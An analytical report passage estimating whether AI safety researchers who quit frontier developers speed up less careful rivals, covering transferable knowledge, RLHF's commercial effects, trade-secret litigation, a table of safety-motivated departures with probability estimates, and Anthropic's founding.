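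This part of their paper is theory, and the example fits frontier developers only loosely. Netflix's viewing records are its own, whereas the leading developers all train large general models, largely on text from the same internet, so their methods should carry over between companies better than a film recommender's would. Their tools and chips differ more, and a researcher who has spent years on Google's own chips would have a lot to relearn at a company that uses Nvidia's.

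### Pretraining, alignment and policy

A pretraining researcher probably has the most to offer a rival in all four categories. Training runs are so expensive that avoiding a single bad decision can save weeks of work, and few people have made those decisions at full scale. u is most likely to be large for people who recently helped plan a run.

Alignment researchers' knowledge varies more in how useful it is to a rival. Some work on post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a model that predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions. They know how their company gets useful behaviour out of its models, which every competitor wants to know. Others look for dangerous behaviour in finished models or study how those models work inside. Their knowledge is mainly useful to a rival's safety team, where it might slow a release as easily as speed it up.

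A policy specialist usually knows little that would help train a model, but does know when the company's next model is due, what worries the company and what it has told governments. Most of this goes out of date within a few months, when the model comes out or the negotiation ends. If a specialist told a new employer that a much stronger competing model was nearly ready, the employer might hurry its own. That effect belongs under R, the race response, because the news would make the employer try harder without making it better at training models.

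### Did RLHF speed up the race?

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a strong reason to think that some of what safety researchers know has commercial value. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model that scores answers. The developers then train the first model to produce answers that score highly.

Alignment researchers helped develop RLHF to make models do what people want. It also made the models much easier to sell. In OpenAI's tests in 2022, people preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later that year, also used RLHF.

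Critics within the AI safety community say that RLHF therefore sped up the race a great deal. They say the same of the effort to build a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant, which people also presented as safety work. Defenders reply that the solution to alignment will depend on how advanced systems are built, so researchers cannot find it in the abstract, and people who refuse to do anything that improves capabilities will have little influence on safety. They expect future alignment techniques, like RLHF, to be useful for both.

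At least one critic accepts that the two kinds of work are hard to separate, and concludes that both should slow down so that society has more time to prepare. The two sides then disagree about whether the extra safety was worth the extra speed. But people on both sides think good alignment work often makes models more capable, which matters more for estimating u. If they are right, an alignment researcher who has never tried to make a model more powerful can still take something useful to a rival.

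It is harder to say how much RLHF sped up AI development. It mostly drew out abilities that models already had from pretraining, and it probably sped up the race by attracting customers, investors and competitors. Another company might have found the same technique a little later, or got most of the benefit by training models on good answers written by people. The critics' claim depends on the length of that delay, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of it.

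Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has described a personal pledge that would have ruled out work on directly improving RLHF, on the helpful, honest and harmless assistant, or on the company's specification of how its models should behave. He says he has never done such work at OpenAI, despite many chances. The closest he came was a study of what goes wrong when a model is trained too hard to maximize its score from an imperfect scorer, and he deliberately focused on how to study the problem rather than how to improve RLHF.

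Gao's account shows that someone at a frontier developer can turn down the most commercially useful safety work. But even the study he allowed himself could help a product team that uses RLHF, because the team would want to know at what point more training starts to make answers worse. His pledge also covers only his own work, and a researcher learns a lot from colleagues who have made no such pledge. An estimate for an alignment researcher should therefore start from what the person had access to and who they worked with. A pledge is a reason to lower v if the person intends to keep it in the next job.

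xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that companies value this kind of knowledge. xAI accused OpenAI of taking its secrets, and its claim eventually narrowed to reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques for its Grok 4 model, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026). The lawsuit doesn't prove what the techniques were worth, because a company may sue a competitor for other reasons, and OpenAI accused xAI of caring more about publicity than the case. But these techniques belong to the same stage of training as RLHF, so a post-training specialist on a safety team could know things that a company would sue over.

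### What the rival would learn anyway

A researcher who leaves speeds up a rival only through knowledge the rival would not have gained by another route in the same period. The term f accounts for this. Each route reveals different things.

A paper can reveal a whole method, but the company chooses what to include. A released model shows competitors what is possible, and if they can download it, they can also inspect its design. Even without seeing inside a model, competitors can copy its behaviour through distillation, which means asking it a great many questions and training their own model on the answers. Distillation passes on some of the results of post-training, but it reveals little about how the company pretrained the model and nothing about the experiments that failed. For this reason, f should usually be lower for post-training methods than for pretraining methods of the same age.

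People who change jobs for ordinary reasons can bring a rival any of this knowledge, including knowledge of what failed. A rival therefore gains more from the first person to join it from a small team than from the fifth. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) describes eight engineers and executives who allegedly left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. If a ninth person from the same teams had followed them because of worries about safety, OpenAI could already have learned much of what that person knew.

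There is no good public measure of how long methods stay private, but one case gives a rough idea. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It published few details and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and coding tests, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. A method for training such a model was therefore public about four months after the o1 preview.

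The method stayed secret for longer than four months, because OpenAI had it before releasing anything. The four-month figure may also be a poor guide to other methods. Every competitor could see from the release of o1 that this kind of training was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek may already have been working on it. OpenAI also said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had used distillation. Outsiders would get no such hint about a trick that makes pretraining 5 percent cheaper, so it could stay private for much longer.

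The small gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models suggests that neither company has many important methods that the other lacks. They could still have reached similar results by different methods, in which case each would learn something by hiring the other's staff. A company further behind has more to learn, but it can also learn more from published work.

If customers can see a method at work and the rival is capable enough to copy it, a reasonable starting value for f is therefore about a third of a year from the model's release. For methods that leave no visible trace, a year is plausible, but it is little more than a guess.

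### What the law can stop

Researchers who leave also have legal duties to their old employers. For those leaving frontier developers in California, the most important duties come from trade-secret law, because the state voids non-compete agreements. A researcher can therefore leave one company in San Francisco and start at a competitor the next day. Mondaq notes that California strengthened its ban from January 2024. Employees can now sue over non-compete clauses, the ban covers agreements signed in other states, and employers must tell staff that the clauses are void.

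Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the former employer has to show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used a secret by improper means. Courts in some states let a company argue that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use what they know. California's courts reject this argument because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete. Merely possessing a secret does not break the law there.

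#### The xAI cases

The suits that xAI brought show how these rules work for AI companies. (The company is now called SpaceXAI. KQED (2026) reported that Elon Musk folded it into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 and renamed it in July.)

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who was about to join OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI claimed that Li had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he stole secrets and tried to hide it. A judge barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that all its confidential material in his possession had been deleted. OpenAI then withdrew its offer. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li also faced a criminal investigation.

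Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI itself in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did before they joined OpenAI but no wrongdoing by OpenAI. She left open the possibility that xAI had claims against a couple of the employees, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

xAI tried again with a narrower claim, that Li had disclosed the Grok 4 techniques in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026 and did not allow another. She found that xAI had not plausibly shown that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets. Even if Li had disclosed them, OpenAI had only received what a candidate volunteered, and the law requires something more active. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI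 Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarised the ruling.

In the latest ruling, on 30 September, a judge refused OpenAI's request for about $1 million in legal fees. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports that the judge refused because xAI's claims had fallen short but were not objectively specious. The rulings in OpenAI's favour did not decide the separate suit against Li.

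The June ruling also shows that the formula for S is incomplete, because it counts only the companies that a leaver joins. Li never started at OpenAI, but if xAI's allegation is true, OpenAI's engineers still heard about xAI's methods. A researcher who interviews at four companies could reveal confidential information at each. They would probably reveal little in each interview, since it lasts hours rather than the years they might spend in a job.

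#### Proving that a rival used a secret

Even a company with a stronger complaint would have trouble showing that a secret made a difference. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains how courts have handled this elsewhere. In one case, a competitor's software had the same odd bugs as the original, which suggested copying. In another, the self-driving company WeRide sued the start-up AllRide, which allegedly had its source code. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. An expert said that nobody could have developed this independently in that time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction.

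The same reasoning is harder to apply to a frontier developer, which constantly releases new capabilities and employs hundreds of people who could have invented them. It would work best against a weak developer that suddenly caught up. Weak developers also have the most to gain from a departing researcher's knowledge, so the law may deter them more than it deters the leaders.

Beck Reed Riden also points out that AI companies admit they don't fully understand how their own models work. This point is weaker, because a company that can't explain why a model gives a certain answer can still look up which code trained it in its records of code and experiments. The main obstacle is that the old employer can't see the new employer's records until a court lets the case proceed.

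Apple's complaint against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, is more detailed. Apple alleges that an engineer used a bug to download dozens of files after he left the company, and that OpenAI's head of hardware told candidates to bring actual parts to their interviews. Apple still has to prove these claims. The case is also about hardware, and parts and drawings are easier to trace than an idea about how to train a model.

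#### Files, secrets and time

Trade-secret law is best at stopping researchers from taking files to a rival. Li's case shows that someone can lose a job over an accusation of taking files, before any trial. The law can also protect a specific secret method that the old employer can name, at least if the employer can find evidence that the rival acquired or used it improperly. It does little to stop a researcher from sharing what they know in a conversation that leaves no record.

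Trade secret law doesn't stop researchers from using their skill and judgement at a rival company. In a 2020 case that Apple successfully defended, a California court held that a company can't sue a former employee merely for using their own knowledge in a new job, because allowing such suits would impose a non-compete after the fact. Researchers can probably use their sense of which experiments are worth running, but they might not be allowed to use a detailed list of last year's failed runs.

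Notice periods and non-competes delay a researcher's move to a rival. British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used long notice periods and non-competes to keep some of its staff in Britain away from competitors for up to a year on full pay. Many unpublished methods lose their value within a year, though general skill barely fades. The delay therefore removes most of the leaver's advantage over other good candidates, so an estimate for someone leaving DeepMind's London office should use a lower f than one for a colleague in California.

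### Likely usefulness by role

The ratings in this table are this report's own judgement of how much more useful a departing researcher would be to a rival than the next-best candidate. They apply to a researcher who brings no files and takes similar work at a capable rival a few months behind the company they left.

| Role | Within three months of leaving | After a year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
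| Pretraining researcher | High | Moderate | Low |
| Alignment researcher who worked on post-training | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Low |
| Alignment researcher who tested or studied finished models | Low | Low | Close to zero |
| Policy specialist | Low, mainly news of plans | Close to zero | Close to zero |

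## Where people who quit over safety have gone

The most direct evidence for p, the chance that a leaver joins a given rival, is where earlier leavers went. Between 2023 and the autumn of 2026, at least ten people left Google, OpenAI or Anthropic and publicly gave the dangers of AI as their reason. None of the ten is known to have joined a less careful developer, but the next jobs of four of them are unknown, and the count excludes people who left without saying why.

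### Which departures count

A departure is a clear case if the person resigned from a frontier developer in 2023 or later and publicly said the main reason was the dangers of AI or wanting to speak freely about them. According to Gulf News' *AI safety debate intensifies as former OpenAI staff calls for stricter oversight*, OpenAI rejected David Robinson's description of its safety practices, but he still counts because the definition relies on the person's own account.

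This rule leaves out several people whom journalists group with the rest. In February 2026, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* described at least four prominent people who had quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, but noted that their exact reasons varied. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* lists Robert O'Callahan of Google DeepMind among those who left in autumn 2026 but doesn't give his reason. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* includes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever in a similar list, although his farewell message expressed confidence in the company. Zarkesh left only partly because of his doubts about Anthropic.

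Four other people are borderline because they gave mixed reasons or worried about something narrower than the dangers of advanced AI. Two more don't meet the rule but appear in the table because their cases show what the rule misses.

The table compares each new employer with the old one, using the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scores. "Outside" means outside frontier development, for example at a nonprofit or university, and includes people who have only announced that they are leaving the industry.

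| Person | Former employer, role and date of leaving | Stated reason | Next post | Destination | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, senior AI researcher, May 2023 | To speak freely about the risks of AI | No new employer; speaks about AI risk | Outside | Yes |
| William Saunders | OpenAI, alignment researcher, February 2024 | A culture that made thorough safety testing difficult | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
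| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher, April 2024 | Lost trust in the company to handle very advanced AI | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI | Outside | Yes |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, head of alignment, May 2024 | Safety had come second to products | Anthropic, alignment research | More careful developer | Yes |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, safety researcher, November 2024 | Fear of the pace of AI development | Independent writing and research | Outside | Yes |
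| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind, alignment researcher, July 2026 | AI could kill everyone | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, safety researcher, August 2026 | A high chance of immense harm within five years | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities | Outside | Yes |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining researcher, September 2026 | Companies are racing irresponsibly to superintelligence | Says he is leaving the industry | Outside | Yes |
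| Joe Benton | Anthropic, researcher, about September 2026 | Nobody can oversee models at the scale of current training | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, oversaw safety reports, autumn 2026 | The company takes too little care | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, senior policy adviser, October 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish | Independent research, then AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies | Outside | Borderline |
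| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of safeguards research, February 2026 | A world in peril from several crises, and his own integrity | Plans to write and study poetry | Outside | Borderline |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, researcher, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Harvard fellowship | Outside | Borderline |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, alignment researcher, July 2026 | The company's deal with the Pentagon | Unknown | Unknown | Borderline |
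| John Schulman | OpenAI, co-founder, August 2024 | To focus on alignment and hands-on research | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab | More careful developer, then new company | No |
| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI, safety research lead, about the end of 2025 | Gave no safety concern as her reason | Anthropic, alignment research | More careful developer | No |

The counts are:

| Destination | Clear cases | Clear and borderline cases |
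|---|---|---|
| More careful developer | 1 | 1 |
| Less careful developer | 0 | 0 |
| New AI company | 0 | 0 |
| Outside frontier development | 5 | 8 |
| Unknown | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 14 |

Anthropic is the only developer that anyone in these counts is known to have joined, so the count for less careful developers is zero whether that means less careful than Anthropic or less careful than Google DeepMind.

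### What the clear cases chose

Leike is the only clear case of someone moving to another developer. He had led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, which the company called superalignment. Fortune (2024) reported that he joined Anthropic in the same month he left, to "continue the superalignment mission". His new team was to study, among other things, how to supervise models on tasks that are hard for people to check. He said his team at OpenAI had also launched the first large language model trained with RLHF, so he probably brought Anthropic some commercially valuable knowledge.

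If Anthropic is the standard for carefulness, Leike's move there from OpenAI slowed a less careful developer without directly helping another. Defenders of quitting predict this outcome. It is less reassuring to anyone who wants every frontier developer to slow down, because Anthropic gained whatever he knew.

Engels had the chance to make a similar move, but he left Google DeepMind for METR in late August 2026 and said he had refused offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Río Negro's *Renuncias en Google DeepMind* (2026) adds that the offers were worth millions, though the post it reproduces mentions only that he received them. Both companies score higher than Google DeepMind in the index, so either job would have counted as a move to a more careful developer. His choice is therefore evidence that some leavers don't want to work for any frontier developer, however it ranks, rather than proof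 that people who quit over safety resist less careful employers.

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Someone who would risk that much to speak freely is unlikely to join a careless company for the salary.

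Hinton's case is weaker evidence about p. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that he resigned from Google to talk more freely about the dangers of AI. He was also 75, an age at which most people who leave a job don't look for another, while a 27-year-old who resigns has decades to change their mind.

Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI two months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that he said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. He also blamed competition for pushing every company to speed up. He is a slightly borderline case because he did not explicitly say that this was why he left, though his announcement strongly suggests it.

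Most of the four people whose destinations are unknown left recently. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its main policy on severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. Benton told Reuters that if companies kept developing AI at this pace, people would not see problems quickly enough to solve them, according to Antena 3's *Chiar credem, în mod sincer, că IA ar putea ucide toți oamenii*. La Nación's *Nos estamos quedando sin tiempo* (2026) reported that Chughtai had worked on the same safety team as Engels. All three could still join any organization. Even if they and Saunders, the fourth, went to less careful developers, six of the ten people who quit would have gone elsewhere.

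### When the motive is unclear

Counts of safety-motivated departures depend heavily on the reasons people choose to give, as Schulman's case shows. He co-founded OpenAI and was the lead inventor of PPO, the training algorithm that OpenAI used for RLHF. He moved to Anthropic in August 2024, three months after Leike did. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and that the company's leaders were committed to that research.

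His actions alone would probably suggest a safety-motivated resignation, since he left the company that several alignment researchers had just accused of neglecting safety and joined the one where their former leader now worked. But he denied that safety was his reason. He may have been telling the truth, or he may have wanted to stay on good terms with friends at a company he had helped to found. Outsiders can't tell which, and under a rule that ignored his denial, whoever did the counting could classify his resignation however they liked.

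Leaving him out matters because a rival could immediately use his knowledge of post-training. In February 2025, after about six months, he left Anthropic and soon became chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, had founded. The index doesn't grade that company. A count of first moves would show him at a more careful developer, but a count made a year later would show him at a new company that might turn out to be careful or careless.

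People who join a start-up can also share what they know with colleagues who later move to a less careful developer. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines had struggled to keep its researchers despite raising about $2 billion, and that Andrew Tulloch, whom many considered a co-founder, had left for Meta. Meta scores well below OpenAI and Anthropic on safety. Nobody has suggested that Tulloch moved because of safety, but he had worked at the start-up with people from more careful companies and could have learned from them.

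Vallone's motive for leaving OpenAI is unknown. She led research there on how ChatGPT should respond to people who show signs of distress or emotional dependence. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic's alignment team, under Leike. If safety concerns drove her move, she is one more person who resigned over safety and went to a more careful employer. If she simply liked the job, her case is not evidence about p for people who resign over safety.

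The borderline cases are difficult for a different reason, because these people did explain why they left. In his letter, republished under the name mrinank in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI. He said he had seen how hard it was, both for himself and for the company, to let values govern actions. But he also said he had achieved what he wanted there, and much of the letter is about poetry, coaching and his sense of calling. He could reasonably be counted as a clear case, which would raise the number outside frontier development from five to six.

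Hitzig warned of a concrete danger that comes from OpenAI's business model more than from the power of its technology. Edwards (2026) reported in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* that she resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, after two years of helping to shape how it built and priced its models. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* summarises her argument that people tell the chatbot about their health, relationships and careers, and that an advertising business built on those conversations gives the company a reason to manipulate them. Someone with this objection could consistently join a developer that carries no advertising, even if it took weaker precautions against catastrophe.

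### Coxon's two moves

Coxon is the only clear case of someone who worked mainly on pretraining. He started at OpenAI in 2023. He told New York Magazine that the job at first felt much like any other mathematical research, and that he was content to leave the philosophy and strategy to other people. By the time he quit, he was frightened of the models his team was about to train. He thought that if the next generation wasn't dangerous, the one after it would be. His remarks come from a feature on eight former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarised for Chinese readers.

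He moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned in September. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, so he gave up all of his by leaving after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which he had just accused of gambling with people's lives, so he would lose money if the accusation lowered OpenAI's value but not if it lowered Anthropic's.

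He worried mostly about how the race would affect Anthropic later. He said he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to make it cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also thought fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pressing on. In his resignation post, which Financial Express' *I resigned from Anthropic* (2026) quotes at length, he argued that a private company had no business starting such a gamble. He wrote that trying to solve alignment in a hurry would make sense only for someone extraordinarily confident that no better path existed.

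One researcher left Anthropic and did not join another AI company. Four months earlier, he had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, presumably bringing three years of OpenAI pretraining experience with him. A tally of only the most recent departures would omit that move. If Anthropic is the standard for carefulness, the move took knowledge from a less careful developer to a more careful one. Anthropic has probably already absorbed much of what he could teach it, and it keeps that knowledge after his resignation.

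It is unclear whether the move in May was about safety. If it was, Coxon first did what Leike did, then decided that a more careful employer wasn't enough. If he moved for the work or the pay, the knowledge he took with him in May wasn't an effect of quitting over safety. Either way, an estimate of p should cover several years and include later moves. Someone who resigns and joins a nonprofit may join a developer eighteen months later, when savings run low or the news looks less alarming. Someone can also join another developer first and leave it later, as Coxon did.

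### Leaving the most careful company

People who leave OpenAI over safety can move to Anthropic, which scores higher in the index and has a large alignment team. People who leave Anthropic have no higher-scoring developer to join. If they think the index is right, they can accept weaker precautions, start something new, or leave frontier development. This could raise or lower p, depending on whether they would rather stop working for developers or join one with a lower score.

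The known cases fit the first of these possibilities. Including the borderline cases and the two that fail the rule, seven people who left OpenAI have known destinations, and three of them went to Anthropic. Two people who left Anthropic have known plans, and neither plans to join another developer. But this is very little evidence, and the difference could easily be luck. If someone picked two of these nine people at random, there would be a 42 percent chance that neither was one of the three who joined Anthropic.

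The year people left may also explain where they went better than which company they left. Most of the OpenAI cases date from 2024, when several leavers objected to that company in particular. Leike thought OpenAI's priorities were wrong, a problem he could escape by changing employers. The Anthropic cases all date from 2026, when more people objected to the race as a whole. Chughtai wrote about the default trajectory of the technology, and Coxon accused two companies. Joining a company with a better safety team wouldn't satisfy a researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast.

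According to 不懂经's summary, the people New York Magazine interviewed had known about the risks when they joined, and some had joined because of them. They left after losing trust in the companies and their leaders. To estimate p, it therefore helps to know whether a person has lost trust in one company or in all of them. Robinson's case is worth following because he left OpenAI in 2026 and criticised both his employer and the culture of the industry. If he joins Anthropic, that would suggest that the employer a person leaves matters more than the year they leave, while avoiding AI developers altogether would suggest the opposite.

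At least one person has reportedly moved in the direction that critics of quitting fear. Alberto writes in *The Singularity Paradox* that Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, left Anthropic for OpenAI. Alberto doesn't say why. Scandinaro may have thought he could do more good at a company with more to fix, and his presence might make OpenAI more careful. His case doesn't belong in the counts, but it shows that concern about catastrophic risk doesn't always stop people from joining a company with a lower safety score.

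### Who is missing from the record

Some resignations attract far more public attention than others. On X, Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter reached about 1 million in 48 hours (Fortune, 2026). In *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Ghaffary (2026) mentions, without naming them, several safety staff who had resigned from major companies in recent months. She also reports that more than 1,000 employees across the major AI companies signed a petition in July for a way to slow development. Very few of the signers can have resigned publicly, so the people in the table are unusual even among worried staff.

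Alberto thinks the bias favors people who change companies. He argues that many people leave the field for Coxon's reasons, but that journalists prefer stories about who has joined which company. This is plausible for business news, which reports new jobs more readily than quiet retirements. But his argument is hard to check because it depends on people who left without attracting attention.

The inclusion rule creates a bias in the opposite direction. People who leave the industry can criticise it more freely than people who join a competitor, who have a new employer and future colleagues to consider. The news may report their move but not their motive, as happened with Vallone and Scandinaro. Because the rule requires a public statement about danger, it will exclude many people who moved between developers because of safety, including any who joined a less careful one. This probably makes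 p look lower than it is.

A public accusation may also change what the person does next. A researcher who has told millions of people that frontier developers are gambling with their lives would find it embarrassing to join one, and some developers wouldn't make an offer. Someone who left quietly faces neither obstacle. The figures in the table are therefore a better guide to where people go after denouncing the whole industry than to where they go after resigning quietly.

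Money has a similar effect. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had been there for years and presumably owned their shares. People with that much saved can work for a nonprofit or write for a year. A junior researcher with rent to pay and a visa that depends on having a job may have to accept the next offer, and reporters are less likely to write about them.

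Some people can't explain why they left, and others do so only later. 不懂经 reports that companies may require leavers to agree not to disparage the company if they want to keep shares they already own. Confidentiality agreements prevented Sharma from sharing two documents he had written about Anthropic's values. Saunders gave no reason when he left OpenAI in February 2024 and criticised its approach to safety only later, while Chughtai waited about two months. Lists compiled in the months they left would have missed them both, so the list for 2026 is probably still incomplete.

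The leaver is often also the one who judges the new employer to be "more careful". In Leike's case the index supports that judgement, although its first edition appeared in December 2024, seven months after he moved. But a researcher who cares most about military uses might rank companies by their defence contracts, and sincerely describe a company as more careful even though the index places it lower. An estimate should use the same published ranking for everyone, whatever the leaver believes.

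Finally, everyone in the table left one of the three companies with the highest scores. Nobody in the record resigned over safety from Meta, xAI, Mistral or a Chinese developer, so it offers no evidence about where such people go. If they mostly move to more careful companies, quitting would look better than it does here.

### A starting value for p

Six people in the clear cases have known destinations, and none of them joined a less careful developer. This doesn't show that p, the chance that someone who quits over safety joins one, is zero. If p were 39 percent, all six would avoid such developers about 5 percent of the time. Including the borderline cases gives nine people with known destinations and lowers the corresponding value of p from 39 to 28 percent. Both calculations assume that these people are a random sample of those who quit over safety, which they aren't.

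Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to make an estimate from a record with no positive cases. It adds two imaginary people to the sample, one who joined a less careful developer and one who didn't. The estimate is 1 in 8, or about 13 percent, for the clear cases alone, and 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, when the borderline cases are included. About 10 percent is therefore a reasonable starting value for someone who resigns publicly over safety. This is the chance of joining any less careful developer, so it has to be divided among them before it goes into the formula.

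The figure still needs adjusting for the person. It should be lower for someone like Coxon, who has denounced the whole industry and says he is leaving it, and higher for someone who leaves quietly, needs a salary soon, or objects only to one company's leaders. It should be higher still for an Anthropic researcher who wants to keep training frontier models. Nobody in the table is known to fit that last description, so any value of p for such researchers is a guess. An error would also matter most for them, because they have so much to offer a rival.

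## When those who leave start a new AI company

None of the fourteen people in the counts founded an AI developer, but an earlier group did. About a dozen people left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. The company now has the highest safety score of any frontier developer and competes with OpenAI for the lead. The founders didn't join a less careful rival, but they may still have sped up such rivals by giving them a new competitor to keep up with.

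### Who founded Anthropic and why

Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and had built several of its safety teams. His sister Daniela had overseen safety and policy. Chris Olah had led the team that studied how models work inside, and Jack Clark had directed policy. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, the 2020 language model that OpenAI later developed into ChatGPT, and Benjamin Mann had worked on it too. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its size, data and computing power increase.

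Amodei says he left OpenAI over safety. Frontier Voices quotes him as saying he wasn't convinced that the company had "a real and serious conviction" about it. He also distrusted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to a profile by The Information that appears in Chinese as 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team worried that the model might match human abilities in general, which delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. He also made much of his team's code private, which may have made the group harder to replace because fewer of the remaining colleagues knew how the code worked.

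People still dispute whether OpenAI lost its safety researchers in the split. Its alignment team had seven members at the time, not counting the people who studied the insides of models. A later tally found four of them still at OpenAI and none at Anthropic. Others reply that the tally omits senior people who guided the team without belonging to it, such as Amodei, who co-wrote its paper on training models to summarise text. It also omits Olah, several policy staff and a safety researcher on another team, all of whom went to Anthropic.

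OpenAI kept most of its alignment team but lost many of the senior staff who had argued for safety. Those who left to start Anthropic included people who had built GPT-3, so the new company could train large models from the start. This matters more than the loss of safety advocates when estimating how the departures affected the pace of AI development.

### How a new company changes the estimate

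When people leave to join a new company that is itself careful, less careful developers gain nothing from hiring them. The remaining effects are the old employer's loss of staff and the race response, meaning how much less careful developers speed up to compete with the new company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. If "less careful" means less careful than Anthropic, OpenAI counts as less careful, so Anthropic's founding sped up the less careful group only if the race response was larger than OpenAI's loss. If it means less careful than Google DeepMind, OpenAI belongs to the more careful group, and only the race response counts.

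O and R also last for different lengths of time. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI lost 30 days of progress in the first year and 10 in the second, by the end of which it had replaced everyone who left, while competition from Anthropic sped up the less careful developers by 5 days every year. The total effect on those developers' progress would be negative for the first eight years and positive afterwards. If competition added 20 days a year, the total would turn positive after two years.

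It is also hard to know at the start whether a new company will be careful. Anthropic's rank comes from an index that began in 2024. Anyone making this estimate in 2021 would have had to rely on the founders' promises.

### What the founders did before they left

Critics in the AI safety community first object to what Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, he wanted a language model capable enough for people to give it feedback about human values. Some colleagues preferred to enlarge the models gradually, but Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, to give OpenAI a long lead, and then delay the model's release. Four of Anthropic's eight founders also co-wrote the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed competitors that bigger models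 would be predictably better.

All of this happened before anyone resigned, so quitting did not cause it. If the group had stayed, they would probably have kept enlarging OpenAI's models. Still, their record is a reason not to assume that people who fear AI will build it slowly.

Hao's history also contains some of the best evidence on what makes rivals speed up. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI's safety team to DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo in favour of larger language models. But it was GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020, that convinced DeepMind to put more resources into them. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, wanted to pool its computing power to train one giant model, but executives refused until ChatGPT, released in November 2022, alarmed them. Meta's leaders weren't interested either, and the large Chinese companies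 treated language models as a sideline, but they also changed course after ChatGPT came out. In this episode, a successful product moved rivals far more than a recruit with inside knowledge did.

### Did Anthropic bring the boom forward?

Anthropic may have hastened the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 and kept it for research. That autumn, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch one within weeks, Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023.

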